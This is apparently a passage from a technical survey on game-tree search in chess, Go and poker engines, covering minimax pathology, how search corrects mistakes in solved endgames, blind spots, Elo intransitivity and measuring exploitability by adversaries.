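| Both lose | It misjudges at least one position | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% |

Evaluating the current position directly would be wrong 10% of the time. Search reduces this error if the player has a winning move, but almost doubles it if both moves lose, because mistaking either losing position for a win is enough to produce the wrong result.

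These errors can build up over several plies. *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) models a game in which every position is won or lost and the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated. If each position has two moves and 38.2% of the leaves are lost, the proportion of lost positions is the same at every level. An error rate of 10% at the leaves then becomes 14% after two plies, 19% after four and 25% after six. With enough plies, the choice of move becomes no better than chance.

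Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, found the same effect in an actual game. The board is a grid of squares randomly marked +1 or −1. The players take turns dividing it into equal strips and keeping only one, and the last square decides the winner. The evaluation function measures the proportion of favourable squares. Nau compared this game with a second version, in which the computer builds up the final values step by step along each line of play, so that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values.

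The table shows how often minimax chose correctly between a winning move and a losing one. Each position had five possible moves, seven moves remained in the game, and Nau tested 3,200 games of each kind.

| Search depth | Unrelated neighbours | Similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

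When neighbouring positions were unrelated, each extra ply of search made decisions worse until the search came close enough to the end of the game for the evaluation to be exact. The number of possible moves also mattered. With only two moves per position, accuracy in the same game rose from 76% at depth 1 to 81% at depth 5.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that the similarity between neighbouring positions is too weak to protect real games from pathology, because a player can spoil almost any chess position with one bad move. Many researchers had thought the similarity was enough, since one chess move usually changes only a small part of the position. In the games Pearl analysed, avoiding pathology required the evaluation error to fall by more than half with every additional ply. But pathology disappeared when he scattered early endings through the tree. Chess has many such early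 endings, and a search that reaches one finds the exact result.

Luštrek supported the argument from similarity with a model in which positions have a range of values instead of just win or loss, and each position's value is close to that of the one before. Deeper search reduced errors under nearly all settings. To check the assumption that neighboring values are close, Luštrek examined 450,000 positions searched by the chess engine Crafty and found that one move usually changed Crafty's evaluation only slightly. However, that evaluation can change little even when a move turns a win into a loss.

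Similar neighbours may not be necessary. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, concluded that pathology disappears if errors become less likely in deeper searches, even if the game tree has no other special property.

Pathology also occurs in some real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that it was most likely when positions offered many moves, neighbouring positions had dissimilar values and the evaluation function returned only a few different scores. In the chess endgames they tested, deeper search helped overall but was harmful in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. Kalah, an African board game, was the first real game in which they found consistent pathology, though only in versions with enough possible moves.

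Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game that either player can win contains positions like the third case in their example. They designed a version of minimax that estimates the error as it passes values up the tree and stops searching deeper where the error would grow. This version played better than ordinary minimax at every depth they tested in a strongly pathological version of Kalah.

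MCTS can also be pathological. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) studied artificial games in which a player with a winning position has only one move that keeps the win. They proved that more search can then lead to worse decisions, even with a perfect evaluation function. If the search explores too widely, it averages over many moves that neither player would choose. Deep in the tree, the proportion of winning positions is almost the same after good moves as after bad ones, so the averages no longer distinguish them.

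The proof requires extreme exploration. For 1,000 visits, the exploration constant would have to be about 8,500, while typical values are around 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan nevertheless found pathology under a wide range of conditions in their experiments on these artificial games. They also used Stockfish to examine chess positions in which the player to move had the advantage. In about 40% to 50% of these positions, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move lost the advantage. Chess therefore contains many positions that resemble the artificial games, but a normal chess engine's policy network or pruning steers most of its search away from the bad moves.

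## Which mistakes does more search correct, and which survive it?

A match score measures how much extra search helped over whole games, but not which moves the search changed or whether the new moves were right. To study individual moves, researchers have given engines single positions and recorded the chosen move at each depth or visit count. They can count mistakes in some endgames that have been solved exactly, but in most positions nobody knows the right move, so they can only count changes.

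### Newborn's hypothesis

In 1985 Monty Newborn proposed a way to predict the value of another ply without playing any games. An engine that uses iterative deepening has a best move after each completed depth, so a tester can count how often that move changes. Newborn assumed that a move found by a deeper search is usually better than the one it replaces. If changes become rarer, the next ply should be worth less. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, give the hypothesis as

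RI(d + 1) = RI(d) × BC(d + 1) / BC(d).

RI(d) is the rating gain from searching d plies instead of d − 1. BC(d) is the proportion of positions in which the engine chooses a different move at depth d than at d − 1. Suppose an engine gains 200 Elo points from its eighth ply and changes its move in 20% of positions at that depth. If it changes its move in 18% of positions at the ninth ply, the formula predicts a gain of 180 points from that ply.

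Newborn tested the idea by having Belle search 447 positions from real games to 11 plies. According to Heinz, the results agreed closely with those of Thompson's matches between copies of Belle. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Crafty search 347 new positions to 14 plies. Crafty changed its move in about 15% to 17% of positions at each depth from 9 to 14, with hardly any decline.

Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own chess program, DarkThought. According to *Experimental Results*, he first removed duplicate positions, and his count of Crafty's changes from the original result file did not match the published numbers. The overall results were still the same. At 11 to 14 plies, the programs found a new best move in 16% of searches on average. DarkThought's rate dropped to 13.7% at 14 plies but was still roughly 15% when Heinz later extended the searches to 16 plies.

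If the formula is right, a flat rate of changes means that each ply from 9 to 14 adds the same number of Elo points. But Fritz 6's gain per ply was still falling between 9 and 12 plies. Noise may explain part of the disagreement. With 347 positions, a rate of 16% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 percentage points, so a gradual fall from 17% to 14% could easily have gone unnoticed.

More basically, a changed move may not be a better one. Heinz objected that a program could switch back and forth between a few good moves forever without playing any better. He suggested counting only "fresh" best moves, which the program had not chosen at any earlier depth. In the 14-ply searches of Crafty and DarkThought, only 30% to 50% of the changes were fresh.

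*How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?* (Guid, Pérez and Bratko, 2007) gives an example of this from the 1961 world championship match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal. Crafty chose the capture Bxd5 at every depth from 2 to 7 plies, then changed its move at each of the next five depths. It switched to a rook move at 8 plies, back to the capture at 9, to a move by the other rook at 10, back to the capture at 11, and to Tal's actual move, Nc7, at 12. Three of the five changes were to moves it had not chosen at any shallower depth. The capture returned only at odd depths, another sign that odd and even depths are hard to compare.

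These reversals also distort comparisons between types of position. With little material on the board, both Crafty and DarkThought changed their moves less often at high depths. Heinz (1999), in *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*, traced nearly all of this drop to fewer returns to the move preferred two plies earlier, while the number of fresh moves stayed about the same.

Averaging over many moves can remove this instability. Guid, Pérez and Bratko used Crafty to rank world champions by how far their moves fell short, on average, of the engine's choices. The players clearly at the top and bottom of the list kept their places even when Crafty searched only a few plies, although its evaluations of individual moves varied a lot with depth.

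### More than 40,000 positions

Guid and Bratko tried to explain why different test sets gave different results. They took every position after move 12 from world championship games, more than 40,000 positions, and had Crafty and Rybka search each one at depths from 2 to 12 plies. Rybka was then the top engine on a Swedish rating list, more than 250 points above Crafty. They grouped the positions by the engine's evaluation at 12 plies, which served as the best available estimate of the true value.

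The table shows how often each engine changed its move in roughly level positions and in clearly winning ones. (The evaluations are in pawns.)

| Engine | Evaluation | Positions | Changes at 3 plies | At 7 plies | At 12 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty | 0 to 1 | 18,038 | 36.0% | 30.5% | 23.2% |
| Crafty | 2 or more | 6,203 | 37.4% | 26.2% | 17.9% |
| Rybka | 0 to 1 | 22,644 | 28.6% | 24.0% | 19.0% |
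| Rybka | 2 or more | 2,133 | 22.4% | 16.3% | 12.2% |

In groups this large, the decline is far bigger than the statistical error, which is about 0.6 percentage points for Crafty's level positions at 12 plies. The rate was also lower when one side was clearly ahead, so the same engine will show fewer changes on a test set with many one-sided positions than on a set of level ones. Johan Steenhuisen had already found such differences in 2005 by running Crafty on several test sets, in some cases to 20 plies. The rate of changes fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions near the end of the game.

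Guid and Bratko checked whether deeper search changed fewer moves late in the game only because one side was usually winning by then. In positions that Crafty scored within half a pawn of level, it changed its move at 12 plies 25.3% of the time before move 20 and 19.3% of the time after move 50. So the phase of the game matters too, though less than Steenhuisen's figures might suggest. The amount of material had no clear effect unless each side had less than 15 points' worth of pieces and pawns left.

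Rybka changed its move less often than Crafty at every depth. Guid and Bratko attribute this to Rybka's better evaluation function, which would fit earlier endgame experiments by Sadikov and Bratko. This is plausible, but the two engines also searched differently, and a nominal ply of one may have covered more than a ply of the other. In a revised version of the study, Guid and Bratko (2007) added a third engine, Shredder, and reached the same conclusions.

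Their tables also let us compare all move changes with fresh ones. In level positions, Crafty changed its move 24% less often at 12 plies than at 7, while its rate of fresh moves fell by about half, from 15.1% of positions to 7.5%. Rybka's fresh-move rate fell from 12.0% to 6.5%.

Fritz's gain per ply also halved over this range, from 169 Elo points to 84. If Fritz had changed its moves at the same rates as Crafty, Newborn's formula would have predicted a gain of about 128 points at 12 plies. If only fresh moves are counted, the formula predicts 84 points from Crafty's figures and 91 from Rybka's. The agreement must be partly luck, because the engines and positions differ and much of Fritz's decline came from draws. Fresh moves also become rarer almost automatically, since each completed depth can add a move to those already tried. Still, the comparison supports Heinz's view that fresh moves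 are the better indicator.

### Endgames with known answers

Endgame tablebases show with certainty whether a move is a mistake. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three and four pieces, including the kings. They used every legal position in which the choice of move could affect the result, and treated mirror images as one position. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela did not have to find the quickest win.

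The experiments compared two of Leela's networks, a strong one with a self-play rating of 3,062 and a weak one rated 1,717, from early in training, after 60 updates from random play. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a thesis on the same experiments, lists the mistakes both networks made at each search budget. The table totals these mistakes across the six four-piece endgames, which together have 20.6 million positions.

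| Visits per move | Mistakes with the strong network | Mistakes with the weak network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy network alone) | 47,581 | 2,061,880 |
| 400 | 714 | 171,936 |
| 800 | 249 | 115,659 |
| 1,600 | 89 | 79,991 |

With the strong network, 400 visits corrected 98.5% of the mistakes, and each further doubling corrected almost two thirds of the remaining ones. In the three-piece endgames, 400 visits were enough for perfect play.

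The weak network benefited much less from search, with each doubling correcting only about a third of the remaining mistakes. Even with 1,600 visits, Leela made more mistakes with the weak network than with the strong network and no search. This fits AlphaZero's ratings in Go, where better-trained networks also gained more from each doubling. A better evaluation makes search more effective at correcting mistakes, even though it leaves fewer to correct.

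Haque then tested the strong network on a harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. A random sample of 1% of all positions contained 830,716 in which the choice of move mattered. Leela made mistakes in 1.86% of these without search, 0.086% with 400 visits, 0.052% with 800 and 0.028% with 1,600. Each doubling of visits therefore corrected about 40% to 45% of the remaining mistakes, compared with 65% in the four-piece endings. One five-piece ending, chosen because it is difficult, is not enough to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the four-piece rate to hold in a full game.

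*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1 on a wider range of endings. Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of the mistakes were crude. In 87% of the cases where Stockfish failed to win with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, White was attacking the pawn. Searching 400 nodes sharply reduced both engines' mistakes in the four cases the researchers retested, and narrowed the gap between the engines. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2,850, far below Stockfish's full strength, so its error rates may be too high.

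### Rare positions and distant wins

One might expect the surviving mistakes to be in the rarest positions or those with the longest wins. Haque sorted positions by decision depth, a rough measure of how far ahead an engine has to look. For a winning position, it is the number of plies to checkmate with best play. For a drawn position, it is the number of plies to checkmate after the losing move that delays mate longest.

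Without search, Leela made the most mistakes at decision depths that occur in few positions, even when those depths were low. A likely reason is that the network had seen few such positions in training, though Haque did not count the training positions directly.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four. In games played by their AlphaZero programs, the frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n. They compared the value network's estimates with exact results from a solver and found larger errors in rarer positions. This was surprising because the rare positions mostly come late in the game, when fewer moves remain, and the solver handled them much faster.

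Errors of this kind should be easy for search to correct. In Haque's tests, the link between rarity and mistakes disappeared once Leela searched 400 visits. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the ending of king and queen against king and rook, every mistake at a decision depth below 35 plies also disappeared.

The result is reassuring about search traps, a known weakness of MCTS. A search trap is a position where a plausible move lets the opponent force a win within a few plies. Alpha-beta search finds the refutation unless it prunes too aggressively, but MCTS can miss it if the policy network underrates the refuting move. With a strong network and few pieces, 400 visits were nearly always enough to avoid such traps. But a few mistakes at low decision depths survived in two other four-piece endings, and middlegame positions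 have many more moves to examine.

A distant win can be easy to find if the engine correctly evaluates the positions after its candidate moves, even when it cannot search as far as checkmate. The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 plies, far beyond the reach of any search. In that position, Leela's policy network gave the highest probability to a winning first move, and its value network also rated that move highest, so the search chose it from the start.

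### When search overrules a correct first choice

In most positions where the search went wrong, the policy network had also been wrong. Haque was surprised to find others in which the network alone chose correctly but the search switched to a mistake. The table shows five of the positions that Haque and colleagues studied in detail. In each, at least one move wins, but the tempting alternative only draws.

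| Pieces besides the kings | Choice without search | When the search chose a winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | Wrong | After a few visits |
| Queen against queen | Right | Wrong at 400 visits, right at 800 |
| Pawn against pawn | Right | From about 2,700 visits |
| Pawn against rook | Wrong | From about 12,000 visits |
| Queen and rook against queen | Right | Up to 36 visits, then not until after 80,187 |

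This happens because the policy probability affects only the bonus U in the formula Q + U, so with enough visits the choice depends almost entirely on Q, the average of the value network's estimates. Estimates that are wrong throughout the part of the tree that the search has reached can outweigh a correct policy, and accurate estimates can just as easily correct a wrong one. In the first position in the table, the policy network slightly preferred the drawing move, but the value network rated the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the one after the drawing move at 0.01.

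The ending with one pawn each shows how a search can eventually get past misjudged positions. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares but only draws with a king move. The policy network gave the two moves almost equal probabilities, 35.6% and 34.8%, but the value network rated the position after the king move higher. In the winning line, both pawns become queens. White's queen then gives check along the back rank and captures Black's queen when Black's king moves away.

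The value network rated the early positions in this line close to a draw and rated the position as winning only at the final check, 15 plies from the start. Up to 1,600 visits, Leela chose the drawing move. At around 2,200 visits, the search reached the positions that the network rated above 0.99, and the average evaluation of the pawn move jumped. Leela played it from 2,700 visits onwards.

The ending with the extra rook took far longer. The search began with a winning rook move, but after 36 visits it switched to a king move that draws. Another drawing king move had the most visits from 3,753 to 80,187, before the search settled on a winning move different from its original choice. The search would therefore have passed a test at 36 visits and failed one at 36,000. Haque calls this local pathology, because deeper search still helped in the ending as a whole.

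Composed chess problems can resist search even longer, as Leela's failure to solve Plaskett's Puzzle showed.

### Go endgames with a half-point margin

Researchers cannot build tablebases for ordinary Go endgames, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But some late positions break up into small regions that no longer affect each other. An exact solver can calculate the value of each region separately and combine the results, even when more than 60 moves remain.

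Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to check KataGo. Their hardest test set was 22 problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each and can win by half a point, so a move that is slightly too small may lose the game. The solver needed clearer boundaries between the regions, so they also used modified versions of the problems with the same local values. They made two easier sets from positions that arise as such problems are played out or simplified.

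The table shows the average percentage of positions in which KataGo chose a winning move.

| Test set | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
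| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The two easier sets flatter KataGo somewhat, because many of their positions have between 4 and 10 winning moves.

Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the hard problems at 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. With 22 problems in a set, one problem changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the fall may be due to only a few positions. But the lack of steady improvement is striking because the program's rating keeps rising with more search.

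One of the original problems has only one winning move. The strong network gave that move a probability of about 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Haque, Husna and colleagues extended the search to 200,000 visits, but KataGo only switched between the losing moves. Its estimated chance of winning stayed at around 30% to 34%, although White wins with best play. In a modified problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later abandoned it for a losing one. It rated the winning and losing moves almost equally high, so more visits gave it little basis for choosing between them.

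Part of the difficulty is that a player has to decide at each turn which region is most urgent, and a search of the whole board treats every order of moves as a separate line. Six moves in each of four regions can be interleaved in about 2.3 trillion ways. By 2013 researchers had seen a related weakness in most Go programs, which could resolve one life-and-death fight (over whether a group of stones can avoid capture) but not two at once.

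KataGo's training offers another explanation. In Husna and Müller's simplified positions where one local value was clearly the greatest, the strong network with 100 visits always found a winning move but found the most valuable move only 74% of the time. KataGo had apparently learned what it needed to win ordinary games, in which a slightly inferior endgame move rarely matters. In the hard problems, the same small misjudgement decides the result, and it recurs in many lines of the search.

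A small error rate per move can add up over a game. With 100 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in 98.3% of the positions from perfect games. With 500 visits per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of such positions when it played them out against the exact solver.

### How fast do the mistakes disappear?

These tests let us compare how quickly search corrects mistakes, instead of how many Elo points it adds. The last column gives the average share of the remaining mistakes that each doubling corrects.

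| Engine and test | Visits | Corrected per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, strong network, four pieces | 400 to 1,600 | 65% |
| Leela, strong network, five pieces | 400 to 1,600 | 43% |
| Leela, weak network, four pieces | 400 to 1,600 | 32% |
| KataGo, weak network, hard Go problems | 100 to 102,400 | about 4% |
| KataGo, strong network, hard Go problems | 100 to 102,400 | no steady fall |

The sets differed in difficulty. Haque tested every legal position or a random sample, most of them easy for a strong engine, whereas Berlekamp and Wolfe deliberately chose hard problems. The table therefore shows that the rate depends heavily on which positions the tester includes, not that search works worse in Go than in chess.

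More search steadily reduces mistakes when a moderately deep search reaches positions that the network judges correctly. This happened in nearly all of the small chess endgames, where captures and promotions soon make the result obvious. More search barely reduces mistakes when the network gives winning and losing moves similar values at every depth the search can reach. A position can be rare or far from the end of the game without belonging to this second group. The 131-ply win was easy for Leela, while KataGo failed on problems with only a few small regions left to play.

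The total can also fall steadily even if more search never corrects a few of the mistakes. Suppose that 10 of Leela's 714 mistakes at 400 visits would remain at any practical search budget, and that each doubling of visits divided the other 704 by 2.95. Leela would then make 249 mistakes at 800 visits and 91 at 1,600, close to the 249 and 89 that Haque counted.

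## Can a rating curve put a limit on an engine's worst mistakes?

Ten persistent mistakes among 714 barely change an engine's error count or its rating. How much they matter depends on the opponent.

Let s(A, B) be the score that engine A can expect against opponent B, between 0 and 1, if each side plays each colour equally often. A rating summarises an average of such scores:

average score of A = sum over all opponents B of w(B) × s(A, B)

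Here w(B) is the share of A's games that it plays against B. Exploitability replaces the average with a maximum:

exploitability of A = (highest s(B, A) that any B can reach) − ½

The ½ is the value of the game, since two perfect players would share the points. The maximum covers every legal way of playing, including ways that nobody has tried. (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for each side separately and take the mean, which gives the same number here.)

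An average does limit the maximum a little. If A's average score is S, it has dropped a share 1 − S of all its points. Even if it dropped all of them against B,

s(A, B) ≥ 1 − (1 − S) / w(B).

An engine that scores 99% overall must therefore score at least 90% against an opponent that plays a tenth of its games. The formula guarantees nothing against an opponent that plays a hundredth of the games or fewer. That includes any adversary trained after the tournament, since it played none of them.

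Ratings can, however, put a lower limit on how exploitable an engine is. In Go, a copy of the retrained AlphaZero with twice the search should score about 80% against it, so its exploitability is at least about 0.3 out of a possible 0.5.

The two measures can be very far apart in practice. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) studied programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, measuring results in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. The margin in each match between the top three programs in a 2016 competition was under 24 units. Lisý and Bowling then wrote an opponent that could look up a program's strategy, worked out how likely each hidden hand was, and planned only one action ahead. It could win more than 3,180 units per hand from every competition program they tested, whereas a player who folds every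 hand loses 750.

Act1, the poker program that was hardest to exploit, had lost to Slumbot, which was easier to exploit. Much of these programs' exploitability came from treating similar hands as identical. Chess and Go engines have no hidden cards to simplify, so the gap between match results and exploitability need not be as large for them.

### A blind spot that costs one game in 10,000

Suppose a Go engine misjudges one kind of position. The position arises in one ordinary game out of 100, and an ordinary opponent finds the refutation one time in 100. The blind spot then turns a win into a loss once in 10,000 games. Against an equal opponent, the engine's score falls from 50% to 49.99%, which lowers its rating by about 0.07 Elo points.

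No normal match can detect this. Without draws, the 95% margin of error shrinks to 0.01 percentage points only after

(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0001)² ≈ 96 million games.

If 90% of the games were draws, about 10 million would be enough. Meloni's whole test of Stockfish had a little over 110,000.

Looking for the blunder itself takes fewer games, but still a lot. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing a failure rate to be below ε takes at least 1/ε ordinary trials. For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 games without a failure, and must be able to recognise one if it happens. If the rate is one in 10,000, a 1,000-game match has about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

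Suppose an opponent knows about the blind spot. It steers the game to the critical position 97% of the time and punishes the mistake in 98% of those games, so it wins about 95% of all games. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 511 Elo points over the engine, although the same flaw had lowered the engine's rating by only 0.07 points.

Uesato and colleagues showed that a rare failure can be easy to find. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. From random starting poses, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 trials. A search that had learned from the falls of earlier, less-trained versions found a failure after about 33 trials. The search could choose the starting pose directly, but an opponent in a board game has to reach the critical position through legal moves.

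### The rating rises while the adversary keeps winning

An engine's blind spot is even harder to detect in self-play handicap matches than in other matches, because both copies share it. The engine might lose far fewer than one game in 10,000 because of the blind spot, and these losses nearly cancel out in the score because they fall about equally on both sides.

In the earlier model, the first side to make a serious error loses. If each doubling of search halves the engine's ordinary errors but doesn't affect the blind spot, each doubling adds 120 Elo points as long as nearly every game contains a serious error.

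Plotted against doublings of search, the rating climbs in a straight line, gaining 1,200 points in ten doublings. It flattens when ordinary errors become so rare that most games are drawn. The adversary's win rate stays at 95% throughout. The rating curve would look exactly the same if the adversary could force the error in only 5% of games, or in all of them.

If the adversary were rated only on its games against the engine, it would always be 511 points ahead, so its rating would rise, absurdly, by 1,200 points over the ten doublings even though the adversary never changed.

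### Ratings that depend on who plays whom

Such an adversary breaks Elo's assumption of transitivity. In an invented example, an engine beats an amateur in 99% of games, the amateur beats the adversary in 90%, and the adversary beats the engine in 95%. The table shows the Elo ratings that different schedules produce, with the amateur's rating set to 0.

| Who plays whom | Engine | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
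| The amateur plays both others, who never meet | +798 | −382 |
| The engine plays both others, who never meet | +798 | +1,310 |
| The adversary plays both others, who never meet | −893 | −382 |
| All three pairs play equally often | +30 | +32 |

Each player ranks first in at least one schedule. In the last schedule, Elo predicts almost even games between all three, although no pairing is closer than 90% to 10%.

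Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the true win rates do not fit Elo's formula exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Any one fixed schedule that connects all the players still leads to a single set of final ratings, so stable ratings are not evidence that the pool is transitive.

Elo's prediction errors can also grow quickly as near-copies of one player enter a pool, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). A tournament between versions of one engine with different search budgets consists almost entirely of near-copies.

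*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can also rank players wrongly when there are no cycles. Suppose X wins 55% of its games against each of Y and Z, while Y wins 95% of its games against Z. If all pairs play equally often, Y collects more points than X and gets the higher rating, even though X is the only player without a losing matchup.

### Does competition already test the worst case?

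There are good reasons to expect a strong Go program to be hard to exploit. It trains against an opponent that is always trying to win and can punish any losing mistake, whereas an image classifier normally trains on pictures that nobody designed to fool it. Wang and colleagues write that average strength in Go should therefore predict worst-case strength, and that self-play will usually have found the easy exploits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that an attacker can make only legal moves, and that playing well does not conflict with playing robustly. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy.

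Self-play is weak here because the opponent is trying to beat a player like itself. Exploiting a blind spot may require moves that would lose against anyone who understood the position. A program that shares the blind spot does not predict that these moves will lead to a reward, so it learns to avoid them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal that reasons the same way may discourage exploration in this way.

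The convergence proofs don't close this gap for actual programs. One classic procedure, fictitious play, repeatedly adds the best reply to the average of all earlier strategies. Finding that reply in Go would require searching the entire game tree. Real training uses a limited number of games and an approximate learner, so it can miss the best reply.

Even a nearly perfect opponent may leave much of a player's weakness hidden. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly perfect program against a weak one in Leduc poker, a very small version of the game. The stronger program won only 30% of what the best possible opponent could have won, because its strategy was designed to be safe against every opponent, not to exploit a particular one.

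### Do cycles disappear at the top?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue that games become more transitive as skill rises. They compare a game's strategies to a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near perfect play. If this is right, an opponent that beats a superhuman engine should normally be a very good player.

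The test used about 1,000 players for each of several board games, built from alpha-beta search at different depths and MCTS with different numbers of simulations. The players were then sorted into clusters. The top cluster was the mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, and each later cluster was found the same way among the players that remained. A large cluster means that many players at that level beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. In all of these games, the largest clusters were at middling strength.

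Human games support the same conclusion. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected more than a billion games from two chess servers and found the most cycles at ratings of roughly 1,300 to 1,700, where most players are. Cycles became rarer at higher and lower ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

These are good reasons to trust ratings among strong players who are all trying to play well, but much weaker reasons to trust them against adversaries. None of the players in the board-game samples had trained to beat one strong program, and human players rarely devote themselves to a single opponent's blind spot. The samples also included Go only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, where search can get close to perfect play. Nobody knows how close a superhuman program is to the narrow tip on a full board.

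The theory also allows for such adversaries. Its strict form divides players into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, so any cycle must lie within a single layer. Since Wang and colleagues' adversaries beat KataGo but lose to most amateurs, KataGo would have to share a layer with those amateurs. In the looser version, based on clusters, a higher cluster is better as a whole, but one of its members can still lose to a much weaker player.

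With the invented win rates above, the engine, the amateur and the adversary form one cluster. The unbeatable mixture uses the engine about 30% of the time, the amateur 34% and the adversary 37%. Without the adversary, the engine would rank first again, so the cluster analysis depends on the sample as much as the ratings do.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that full-board Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player identifies itself by the order in which it fills its own half of the board, and the two players then produce the result that a prescribed table gives for that pairing. These strategies are very weak, so the proof is compatible with a narrow top. However, they warn that learning algorithms may find weak strategies that beat the required opponents, so cycles may affect algorithms more than humans.

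### Would enough search remove every error?

A search that reached the end of every line would need no evaluation function and would have no blind spots, but it is far from practical. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in Go at about 10^170. An engine that searches 10 million positions would have to double that number about 540 times to examine them all, or about 260 times if perfect pruning reduced the total to its square root.

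MCTS can find the best move without visiting every position, but it is guaranteed to find it only in the long run. Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that this can take an extremely long time for UCT, a form of MCTS that predates AlphaGo. Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected the proof in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* and extended it to AlphaZero's formula.

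Their example is a chain of D decisions, at each of which the player can stop or continue. Stopping at the first gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and each later stop gives 1/D less than the one before, but continuing to the very end gives 1. Because the rewards for stopping keep falling until the end, a search that averages rewards keeps returning to the early exits. The number of visits it needs to find the best line grows roughly like 2^(2^D), with a correction to the upper exponent that grows only with the logarithm of D, whereas examining the whole tree takes about 2^D steps.

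The example has no opponent, and its policy network rates both choices equally at every step. A good policy could lead the search straight to the end. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) rightly objects that such worst-case bounds do not explain why UCT works well in Go with a limited number of visits. These bounds are a poor guide to typical positions, but an adversary can choose unusual ones. If the adversary finds an error, the bounds rule out any general guarantee that a few more doublings will correct it.

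### What could a rating curve tell a user, and what would a worst-case curve measure?

A rating curve can predict results within the pool that produced it. It can show which of two tested engines is likely to win, how much a faster computer would help, and roughly what would happen at a search budget between two measured ones. It also puts an upper limit on how often severe mistakes lose points in ordinary games. An engine that scores 99% against its usual opponents cannot be losing 2% of those games through a blind spot. That limit may be enough for someone who will only face such opponents.

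A worst-case curve needs a different quantity on its vertical axis. Exploitability itself is a poor choice because it reaches its maximum too easily. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose measuring how hard the exploit is to learn. For an engine with N visits per move, one could therefore record

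W(N, C) = the highest win rate of any attack found at a training cost of at most C.

For a fixed C, this gives one curve over the search budget. One can also plot, for each search budget, the lowest C at which an attack wins a given share of its games, such as half.

The tester has to look for new attacks at every search budget. An attack trained against an engine with little search may fail against the same engine with more, even though a slightly different attack would succeed. The tester also has to limit the attacker's own search, since otherwise the attacker could be just a stronger copy of the engine. Wang and colleagues guard against this by tracking the attacker's training and playing time and checking that the attacker loses to players the engine beats.

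Each point on the curve would still be only a lower bound, because a better attack may exist. Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat a chess version of AlphaZero after 50,000 training steps, but not versions with 100,000 or more. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In poker, Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent lost 536 units per hand to one program when it used only the bet sizes that program was designed for, although an exact calculation showed that the best opponent with those bets would have won 90. With a choice of 56 bets, the simple opponent won 2,403.

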